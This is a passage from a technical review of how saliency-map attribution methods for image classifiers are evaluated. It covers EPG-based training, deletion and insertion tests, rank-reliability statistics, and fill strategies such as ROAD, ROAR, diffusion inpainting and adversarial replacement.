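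The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 on both datasets. For maps computed at the input, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached an EPG of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The highest EPG for a conventional ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 of 69.0%. On VOC, training with boxes for only 25 images raised EPG by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Enlarging the training boxes by as much as 50% hardly affected the result.

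The L1 loss still did best on IoU. Each loss did best on the score it most resembles, so the EPG alone can't show which loss is better. The on-object EPG is a somewhat more independent check, because the Energy loss never uses the object's outline. The Energy loss also scored higher on this check than the L1 loss, which rewards background inside the box as much as the object.

When a classifier is trained to raise its EPG score, a higher score is weak evidence about the attribution method. The classifier may have stopped using the background, or it may still use the background in a way that the map no longer shows. Either change lowers the loss. A higher score on new images shows that the change in the maps generalises, but not which of the two caused it.

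Accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds is better evidence. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes. In its training set, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, while the test set also contains the reverse combinations. They supplied bounding boxes for 1% of the training images. With a B-cos network and maps computed at the input, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. If training had changed only the maps and the network still relied on the background as much as before, accuracy on these images would probably not have improved.

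The same loss can also direct a network towards the background. When the task was to recognise land or water, Rao and colleagues rewarded attribution outside the box, and accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. The researcher's choice of region therefore determines what counts as good localisation here.

The Energy loss did not always help. When applied to Input×Gradient maps at the input of a conventional ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land from 53.7% to 47.9%. When applied to maps at the last layer of the same kind of network, it raised accuracy to 60.7%. These averages come from only two runs without the loss and four with it, so the drop is uncertain. Even so, training for a high EPG doesn't guarantee a classifier that relies on the object. Rao and colleagues measured only classification and localisation, and running deletion on the trained networks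 would have been a useful further check.

### Deletion and insertion on newer networks

For a 2026 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a ViT-Base transformer and the image encoder of CLIP. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives these averages for 5,000 ImageNet validation images:

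| Method | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ViT insertion | ViT deletion | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.248 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
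| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.360 | 0.067 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.493 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.068 |
| IG-IDGI | 0.377 | 0.063 | 0.406 | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.062 |
| Blur IG | 0.259 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 0.100 | 0.268 | 0.066 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.307 | 0.065 |
| Random-direction IG | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.145 |

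On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Guided IG, a version of Integrated Gradients that adaptively chooses its path from the reference image, has the best deletion score but only the seventh-best insertion score. The insertion and deletion rankings agree in the RISE paper but not here, probably because this comparison includes methods that produce pixel-level maps as well as coarse ones.

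Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree in ranking the methods. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Computed from the table, with methods ranked from best to worst on each score, the correlation between insertion and deletion is −0.15 on ResNet-50, 0.46 on the ViT and 0.19 on CLIP. With only 11 methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Removing Grad-CAM alone changes the ResNet-50 value from −0.15 to 0.14.

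Insertion and deletion seem to favour different kinds of map, and noise in the averages is not the main reason they agree weakly. The insertion rankings on any two of the three networks correlate at 0.80 to 0.94, and the deletion rankings at 0.41 to 0.71. These correlations are higher than those usually found between the insertion and deletion rankings on the same network.

The absolute scores agree less well between papers. Kowsar and colleagues hid squares of 10 by 10 pixels and reported an insertion score of 0.248 for occlusion on ResNet-50, while the sliding window in the RISE paper scored 0.662 on the same type of network. The size of the hidden square and the settings of the insertion test could both contribute to the gap.

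Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient have identical scores on both transformers. Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass backwards through ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero. Standard vision transformers use a different kind of unit, so the two methods probably produce the same maps there. More worryingly, the supplement's columns for two further metrics, PIC and AIC, contain the same number in every row. This may be an error in the code or the table, and it's a reason to wait for a replication before relying on small differences.

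### How consistent the scores are from image to image

An average hides whether a method wins on most images or only on some. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with statistics that psychologists use to check their tests. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the attribution methods by a given score, and measured how well the raters agreed. Their statistic was Krippendorff's α:

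$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the methods rank in the same order on every image, $D_o$ is zero and α is 1. Random rankings give an α of about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative α.

Suppose three methods rank in the order A, B, C on one image and A, C, B on another. The ranks of A, B and C differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the average squared difference is 2/3. Pairs drawn at random from the six ranks 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 have an average squared difference of 1.6, so α is 1 − (2/3)/1.6, or 0.58. If the order on the second image were C, B, A, α would be −0.67. With thousands of images and no ties, α almost equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings on two randomly chosen images.

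Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes), and it reached 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images: gradient magnitude, Input×Gradient, deep Taylor decomposition (related to LRP) and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values). They also included an edge detector as a control, because its output doesn't depend on the network.

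They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, in both orders, and computed the AOPC. They also tested F, the correlation between a pixel's value in the map and the change in output when only that pixel is replaced. For the AOPC, the table gives α with 100 pixels removed. The first number in each cell includes the edge detector and the second excludes it.

| Score | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
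| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| F | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.09 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the best value here is 0.48. Part of that agreement comes from the edge detector, which ranks low on most images when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The four real attribution methods are harder to rank consistently.

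Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to the quality of maps on future images. That is right for a single image, but a low α doesn't make the average ranking unstable. The Spearman–Brown formula, another tool from psychometrics, estimates the reliability of a ranking averaged over $n$ images:

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

Ten images are enough for a reliability of 0.9 when α is 0.48, and about 216 are enough even when α is 0.04. A benchmark with thousands of images can therefore establish which method has the better average score on similar images. But the method with the better average may not produce the better heatmap for a particular photograph.

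The scores also depended on the image. For most-relevant-first AOPC, the scores of any two methods correlated across images at 0.47 to 0.67 on average, so an image that scored high with one method tended to score high with the others, possibly because its prediction was easy to destroy whichever pixels were removed first.

The two removal orders gave nearly opposite rankings. Input×Gradient and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and Input×Gradient came last. The edge detector is a control, and its map contains no information about the network. But it assigns low values to flat areas of colour, and replacing these areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses.

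Negative values in the Input×Gradient and SHAP maps made the reversal stronger. Tomsett and colleagues removed the most negative pixels first, but on most images the network's confidence was already so high that removing evidence against the class could hardly raise the output. Both methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8.

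Across images, AOPC under most-relevant-first removal correlated with AOPC under least-relevant-first removal at 0.77 for SHAP, 0.53 for Input×Gradient, 0.28 for gradient magnitude, 0.16 for deep Taylor decomposition and 0.11 for the edge detector. A good map has a high AOPC under the first order and a low one under the second. If the correlations use the raw values, as the paper's definitions suggest, then images with a good score under one order tend to have a bad score under the other, most strongly for SHAP.

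Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network, and they present the result as an illustration that scores can be unreliable, not as a general estimate. They recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset. A later paper, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), uses the same tools, α and the correlation between methods, as tests that a saliency metric should pass, on the grounds that an unreliable metric can't be valid. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) instead changes how the classifier is trained to raise α, which assumes that the classifier causes part of the inconsistency.

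*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) looks for redundant metrics by correlating pairs of metrics across images and averaging the result over attribution methods. This average can hide large differences between methods. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the five correlations between the two removal orders average 0.37, but the correlations for SHAP and the edge detector are not close to that value.

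### Whether a lead on the EPG carries over to deletion

Tomsett and colleagues tested no localisation score, and the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues doesn't include the EPG. The closest evidence comes from the final-layer experiments, in which Gairola and colleagues computed both the EPG and least-relevant-first deletion curves on ImageNet. The table shows how the change from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy affected each score:

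| Backbone | Attribution method | EPG | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Grad-CAM | Better, except on DINO | Worse |
| B-cos | Other methods | Better | Mostly better |
| Conventional | LRP | Better | Better |
| Conventional | Grad-CAM | No consistent gain | Mixed |
| Conventional | Other methods | Better | Mixed |

Gairola and colleagues summarise the deletion results as an improvement in most cases. On conventional backbones, however, only LRP improved consistently on deletion. The other methods, apart from Grad-CAM, improved on the EPG but did not reliably improve on deletion. In most cases, Grad-CAM on B-cos backbones improved on the EPG but got worse on deletion.

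Even where both scores improved, the slower decline during pixel deletion may be partly due to the switch from softmax to sigmoid probabilities rather than to a better map.

Comparisons on a single classifier avoid this problem, but the scores can still disagree. In Danese and colleagues' tests on industrial defects, Occlusion scored much better than RISE on the EPG but slightly worse on deletion. This result suggests that a method's lead on the EPG is a poor predictor of its rank on deletion, so anyone who needs both scores has to measure them on the same maps.

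## Experiments that change how pixels are removed

A deletion test replaces parts of a photograph with grey, black, blur or noise. The classifier's score can fall because the replaced pixels held evidence for the class, or because the altered picture no longer resembles anything in the training set. The main objection to deletion is that the curve mixes these two effects, so a steep fall need not mean that the saliency map highlights the right pixels.

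### Lost evidence or a damaged picture

Training shapes a classifier's behaviour only on pictures like those in the training set. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore object to judging a classifier by its output on half-blackened images, which are unlike those it was trained on. They add that the colour used to fill deleted pixels can supply evidence as well as remove it. Suppose a classifier distinguishes black cats from white cats. Setting a black cat's pixels to zero paints them black, so the "black cat" score may stay high or even rise, although the test counts those pixels as removed.

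Picard and colleagues tested whether common fills are neutral by showing images that contained only the fill to a ResNet-50. A neutral image should make all classes about equally likely, but the network confidently predicted a class for many fills.

A random removal order gives a more direct measure of the damage, because it contains no information about the model. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, included one when they tested three convolutional networks on ImageNet, a collection of pet photographs and a collection of brain scans. They masked 5% to 50% of each image, most relevant parts first. At each level, they divided the loss of accuracy by the loss under complete masking, and then averaged the results, so a high score is good:

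| Removal order | Filled with zeros | Filled from neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 |

When removed pixels were replaced with zeros, removing pixels according to Grad-CAM did no more harm than removing them at random. Grad-CAM did far better than random removal, and also overtook Integrated Gradients, when the replacement values were interpolated from neighbouring pixels. The interpolation uses only pixels that remain visible in both versions, so it adds no information about the original image, and the different results must come from how the networks respond to the fill. The networks probably respond differently because random removal scatters small holes over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's highest values form a compact region.

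### Eleven replacement values for the same maps

Picard and colleagues tested a wider range of replacements for the deleted pixels. The 11 they tried included noise, single colours such as black or the dataset's mean, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 validation images.

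The deletion ranking changed so much from one fill to another that a researcher could pick a fill to favour a particular method. The insertion ranking changed much less. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 maps, the deletion ranking was just as unstable as on the ResNet-50, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable.

Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the area under the deletion curve came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image that contains only fill, so it favours maps that quickly make the image familiar to the network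 again. Different fills may therefore produce the same ranking because they all favour such maps.

Part of the contrast comes from the shapes of the curves. In the four-region example of the lake photograph, the deletion scores are 0.90, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and 82% of the area under their curve falls in the first two steps. The insertion scores are 0.05, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, and only 36% of the area falls in the first two steps and 67% in the first three. An insertion curve takes most of the run to reach 80% of its area, whatever the fill.

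A large in-distribution share also does not make deletion a reliable test. Once the score has collapsed, the remaining steps add little area, whether the collapse came from lost evidence or from damage to the image. The share does not show which steps produce the differences between maps.

Picard and colleagues then looked for a fill that both removes information, measured by how far the logits shrink, and keeps the picture close to the training data. None of the standard fills did both. The fills that removed the most information produced the pictures least like the training data, while more of the object remained recognisable with fills that stayed closer to it.

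Their own fill is an image computed separately for each network. It has the average frequency content of the dataset, and an optimiser adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns lie:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $r$ contains the average strength of each frequency, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ gives the features that enter the network's last layer. If all these features are zero, the logits equal the last layer's constant terms.

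This fill achieved a better compromise than the standard ones, but the comparison favours it. The optimiser shrinks the features from which the network computes its logits, and those same logits are used to measure information removal. Picard and colleagues did not show that rankings under the new fill are more accurate, and they acknowledge that the optimiser may miss the best solution. Each network also gets its own fill, which makes networks harder to compare.

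### Grad-CAM under zero masking and blur

The choice of fill also decided the ranking in Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*. The coefficient in the title compares two versions of each image. One keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, and the other keeps only the rest. Let $P_{\text{high}}(k)$ be the accuracy after replacing the lowest-ranked $k$% of the pixel values, $P_{\text{low}}(k)$ the accuracy after replacing all the others instead, and $P_0$ the accuracy on intact images. The coefficient is then

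$$C(k) = \frac{k}{100}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{high}}(k) - P_{\text{low}}(k)}{P_0}$$

The final score is the area under $C(k)$ divided by the area under the line $k/100$. A map scores 1 if the high-ranked pixels always preserve full accuracy and the low-ranked ones always reduce it to zero. The factor $k/100$ gives heavily altered images the most weight, with half of the total going to values of $k$ above 71, where the first version keeps less than 29% of the image.

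Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested a MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on 100 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | Zero masking | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Input×Gradient | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| One-step Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.68 |

Grad-CAM fell from first place to last, although its own score hardly changed. Oliva and Lago-Fernández attribute its earlier lead to zero masking. They argue that with pixel-level maps, zero masking overwrites isolated pixels all over the image, which disrupts the classifier even when those pixels are irrelevant, while with Grad-CAM it removes compact patches and creates few artificial edges. In their view, blurring removes this disadvantage for pixel-level maps and shows that they were better all along.

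The second half of this account is open to doubt. One-step Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and a reference image. With a reference of all zeros, this is exactly Input×Gradient, and the two methods tie under zero masking. They differ by 0.27 under blur, so the blur test apparently used the blurred image as the reference too. In a linear model, a method is guaranteed an advantage when its reference matches the values that replace deleted pixels, and something similar may help both versions of Integrated Gradients here.

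The blur is also mild, so each pixel changes little. Its 15 by 15 window corresponds to a smoothing width of about 2.6 pixels under the default rule of OpenCV, the software used. Yet Integrated Gradients reached 0.80, which requires a large gap in accuracy between the two versions of an image. The gradient helps select changes that lower the score, and many of these small changes together may act like an adversarial attack. In that case, the test partly measures how easily the network can be fooled.

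As an independent check, Oliva and Lago-Fernández measured how often the top 1% of values lay inside the annotated box. The share was 78% and 79% for the two versions of Integrated Gradients, 70% to 71% for the other pixel-level methods, and 65% for Grad-CAM. This order resembles the ranking under blur. But agreement with the box can't show which fill is right, because a network may use the background.

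In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a parachutist, the top 1% of the Grad-CAM map lay entirely in the blue sky. When only those pixels were kept, the network still predicted the correct class with a confidence of 0.96. In a similar photograph with a grey sky, the confidence was 0.01. The blue sky was enough for the prediction in the first photograph, even though the map did not overlap the box.

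### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol and colleagues list three choices that can affect a deletion score: the size of the removed units, the fill, and whether the curve follows the predicted or the annotated class. They did not vary the size of the units, but they compared four ways of removing patches on a test set of 116 breast scans. Their classifier uses a vision transformer, so one of the four was attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's attention calculations without painting anything over it. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where low is good, for a random order and four of the attribution methods:

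| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The random order shows the damage most clearly. Its area is 0.512 when patches drop out, but 0.355 when they turn black. The value used for black was far below any intensity in the test scans. With this value, the choice of patches hardly mattered, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A three-class classifier would also be expected to average about one third if its output no longer depended on the scan.

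In the experiments by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients across layers, take the top two places under all four fills, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap between the methods and a random order changes most across fills. These results support a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The study's tables also give two scores for another method, GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, in what appears to be the same attention-masking test, so small differences in the middle of the ranking are not very reliable.

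The ranking also depended on how many patches were removed. With attention masking, the top two methods tied at 0.336 over the full run, but Gradient Attention Rollout led 0.110 to 0.117 over the first 30% of patches.

The most important choice may have been whether a map explains one class. Some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class. To compare class-specific methods fairly with these, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the random result of 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with two methods that use attention weights alone, at 0.407 and 0.413. Much of the class-specific methods' apparent lead over attention maps therefore came from information about the class.

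### Transformers and missing patches

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a pixel can only be removed by replacing its value with another. A vision transformer can run on an incomplete set of patches, or tokens. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used this property in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* to study the bias that blacked-out pixels cause. Blacking out patches pushed the predictions of convolutional networks towards unrelated classes, whereas the predictions of transformers that dropped the tokens stayed much more stable.

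Zhu and colleagues provide weaker evidence that transformers also cope better with painted pixels. They used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily the confidence declined during ordinary deletion. It is 1 if the confidence falls at every step and about 0 if there is no trend. Averaged over 11 attribution methods, τ was 0.61 for a vision transformer and 0.50 for a ResNet-50. The transformer's confidence declined more steadily for eight of the methods.

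Painting over pixels still causes problems for transformers. A detector of unusual inputs separated the altered images from ordinary ones almost as well on the transformer as on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.90. Picard and colleagues also found that deletion rankings were unstable on their transformer when they replaced pixels in its input images. Dropping tokens gives the clearest advantage, but it works only for transformers and only at the resolution of their patches.

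### Retraining after removal

If a classifier reacts badly to holes it has not seen before, one remedy is to train it on images that have them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the same share of highest-ranked pixels in each, and trains a new network on the altered training images. A large loss of accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary, several methods scored close to a random ranking.

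ROAR's results can mislead because the maps explain the original network, not the new one. For example, a faithful map of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark highlights the watermark, so ROAR removes it from every picture. The new network then learns to recognise the horses themselves, and its accuracy may hardly fall, which would make the faithful map look useless. The same happens whenever evidence is redundant, because a network that can no longer use the hull of a boat can learn to rely on the sail.

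ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the removed pixels contained for any network that could learn to use it, whereas a deletion test is supposed to measure which pixels one particular network uses. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a new network for each attribution method and removal level.

### Leakage through the shape of the mask

Retraining creates a further problem, because the position of the removed pixels can reveal the class. For example, a method might mark the top-left corner of every boat picture and the bottom-right corner of every aeroplane picture. A new network can then infer the class from which corner is blacked out, or from which corner is left when everything else is removed. Accuracy therefore stays high in both cases, which makes the method look bad when ROAR removes the most relevant pixels and good when it removes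 the rest.

Information theory makes the distinction precise. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $\tilde{x}$ for the image that remains. The total information about the class is

$$I(C;\, \tilde{x}, M) = I(C;\, M) + I(C;\, \tilde{x} \mid M)$$

The first term on the right is the information from the mask's shape, and the second is the evidence in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour usually makes the mask visible, so a retrained network can use both. A network that was not trained on masked images may also respond to the mask's shape, for example by classifying a boat-shaped black region as a boat.

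Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tried to hide the mask instead of retraining. Their method, ROAD, replaces each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours:

$$x_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\, x_j + \epsilon$$

In the version Hsieh and colleagues describe, the four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1. If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. The small noise term $\epsilon$ makes the smoothness of the filled area less noticeable. The original classifier then scores the result, so no retraining is needed and the network stays the same.

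ROAD works best when the removed area is too large for the fill to restore its content. A single pixel removed from a patch of blue sky is filled from its neighbours with almost its original colour, whereas a removed dog's head becomes a smooth blur of the surroundings. Removing the same percentage of pixels may therefore delete much less information when a map's high values are scattered than when they are compact. This could partly explain Grad-CAM's advantage over Integrated Gradients in the comparison of fills by Hsieh and colleagues.

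### Combining both removal orders

Another approach accepts the damage and tries to cancel it. Suppose the score is the remaining evidence $e$ minus a penalty $d$ that depends only on how many pixels the test has removed. Let $L_k$ and $H_k$ be the pixels that remain after removing the $k$ least relevant or the $k$ most relevant ones. The difference between the two scores is then

$$\big(e(L_k) - d(k)\big) - \big(e(H_k) - d(k)\big) = e(L_k) - e(H_k)$$

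*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compares deleting the most relevant pixels first with deleting the least relevant first. It calls the difference between the two results symmetric relevance gain (SRG). This is essentially the area between the two deletion curves, which Samek and colleagues had used before. Under either order alone, the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill used to replace deleted pixels. The paper reports a more stable ranking under SRG.

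Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills on a ResNet-50, and the SRG ranking still changed. They suspect the original study included only fills that leave much of the information in place.

Another possible cause follows from the formula. The damage cancels only if it depends solely on the number of removed pixels, but it also depends on their arrangement. In a pixel-level map, the most relevant pixels may form scattered dots along edges, while the least relevant ones form large flat areas. Blacking out the same number of pixels then causes different damage under the two orders, so subtracting one result from the other no longer isolates the evidence.

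### Fine-tuning on masked images

F-Fidelity (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the classifier on images with randomly chosen parts masked, which is a compromise between retraining the network and leaving it unchanged. The random masks don't come from any attribution method, so they contain no clue about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method. The test then masks a random selection of the parts that the map ranks highly, in amounts that were also used during fine-tuning.

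This addresses both the unfamiliar holes and the leakage caused by retraining on method-specific masks. The scored network still differs from the original, though less than under ROAR. Zhu and colleagues object to this difference because they want to know whether a map is faithful to the original model. Fine-tuning might, for instance, teach a network that relied on a watermark to use other parts of the picture when the watermark is missing. The original network's map would then look less faithful than it is. Comparing the two networks' predictions on intact images would not rule this out, because the networks could make the same predictions while depending on different pixels.

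### Diffusion inpainting

Zhu and colleagues keep the original classifier and try to produce realistic pictures instead. Their method, FUD, fills the removed area with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. It removes the least relevant pixels first. At each step, the diffusion model moves the image $x^t$ in the direction

$$\nabla \log P(x^t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x^t)$$

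The first term makes the picture more like a real photograph. The second uses the gradient of the classifier under test to keep the generator from adding new evidence for the class $y$. Since that gradient is unreliable on noise, FUD applies the second term only in the last 5% of the steps. After every step, FUD restores the kept pixels to their original values.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the detector was worse at telling FUD's pictures from ordinary images. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.88 to 0.65 for a vision transformer, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence also declined more steadily. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50, for example, Kendall's τ rose from 0.22 to 0.69. Part of this gain may come from the removal order, because a most-relevant-first curve can reach its lowest level early and then fluctuate, which lowers τ even if the map is good.

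A realistic picture is useful only if the deleted information is gone, and some of the evidence for FUD suggests that much of it remains. Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's pictures scored better than those of other tests on seven measures of image quality. Those measures compare each picture with the original photograph, so a generator that restored every deleted pixel would get the best possible score. With half of the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients, the structural similarity to the original was 0.948 (1 means identical), so the diffusion model had evidently reconstructed most of what the test was meant to delete.

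Picard and colleagues had raised this problem for inpainting in general. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the generator paints in new snow, which the classifier can still use. Picard and colleagues also show that a diffusion model can reconstruct pictures with the same content from two very different masks, one random and one structured, so the maps that produced those masks would get the same deletion score.

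FUD's second term is meant to prevent this, but it makes the fill depend on the classifier's gradient again. The fill can then lower the score by changing pixels in ways that affect only that classifier, as an adversarial attack does. Zhu and colleagues decided against the opposite removal order partly because this term would amplify such effects. FUD also takes a few seconds per image at each removal step, whereas painting pixels black takes almost no time.

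### Adversarial replacement

The AIM method of Hsieh and colleagues makes the adversarial attack the whole point. It first computes a complete adversarial copy of the image, $x^{\text{adv}}$, by repeatedly changing the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It then copies the adversarial values into the part that the map selects:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

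$M$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Hsieh and colleagues make the attack just strong enough that copying the entire image reduces accuracy to about chance. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2025) had already proposed changing pixels adversarially instead of deleting them.

To judge the fills, Hsieh and colleagues ranked the attribution methods separately under each removal order and correlated the two rankings. These are the average correlations over the three networks for each image collection:

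| Image collection | Adversarial values | Neighbouring pixels | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Pets | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| Brain scans | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

When removed pixels are replaced with zeros, the two removal orders tend to produce opposite rankings on ImageNet, as in Tomsett and colleagues' small-network experiment. With either AIM or interpolation, the rankings correlate positively. AIM's results vary less across datasets, but interpolation does better on ImageNet. AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of 48 settings, which included tests on audio and brain waves.

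Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the orders does not prove accuracy. Fills that leave information behind can produce stable rankings for the wrong reason. A correct test can also produce disagreement, because one order measures whether the top pixels are necessary and the other whether they are sufficient.

In their second check, they expect a random map to show no difference between the two removal orders, and they interpret any difference as bias in the fill. The proof by Hama and colleagues implies that the expected difference is zero with every fill, so passing the check is little evidence that a fill is unbiased. On images, the measured differences were 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeros and 0.022 for interpolation. Zeros pass as well as AIM does, although filling with zeros caused the reversed rankings.

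AIM's main weakness is that it measures sensitivity to an attack, which may differ from dependence on evidence. In a linear model, an attack that changes every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ at pixel $i$. The best order therefore ranks pixels by the size of their weights, regardless of the weights' signs or what the picture shows. This may explain a result on audio spectrograms (higher scores are better). With AIM, the signed gradient scored 0.003 and its absolute value 0.427. With interpolation, the signed gradient scored higher, at 0.657 against 0.367.

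### How far the repaired rankings agree

Hsieh and colleagues scored the same maps with three fills, so their image results allow a direct comparison of the fills. The table gives Spearman correlations between the average rankings of their eight attribution methods, calculated from the published scores. The middle column uses only most-relevant-first removal, and the last column uses the difference in score between the two removal orders, as SRG does.

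| Fills compared | Most relevant first | Difference between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and neighbouring pixels | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial and zeros | −0.64 | 0.90 |
| Neighbouring pixels and zeros | −0.64 | 0.95 |

The two repaired fills give almost the same ranking, even though one attacks the network and the other only smooths the image. Deleting the most relevant pixels first and replacing them with zeros gives nearly the opposite ranking. Taking the difference between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first results makes the ranking with zeros agree with those from the repaired fills, which supports SRG.

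However, all the high correlations reflect the same broad result, that the four methods in the Grad-CAM family beat the four based on pixel gradients. Differences within the Grad-CAM family are too small to matter. Hsieh and colleagues report that SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranks best under AIM and Grad-CAM ranks best under the other fills, but under AIM SmoothGrad-CAM++ scored 0.538 and Grad-CAM scored 0.533, with standard deviations of about 0.1 across datasets and networks.

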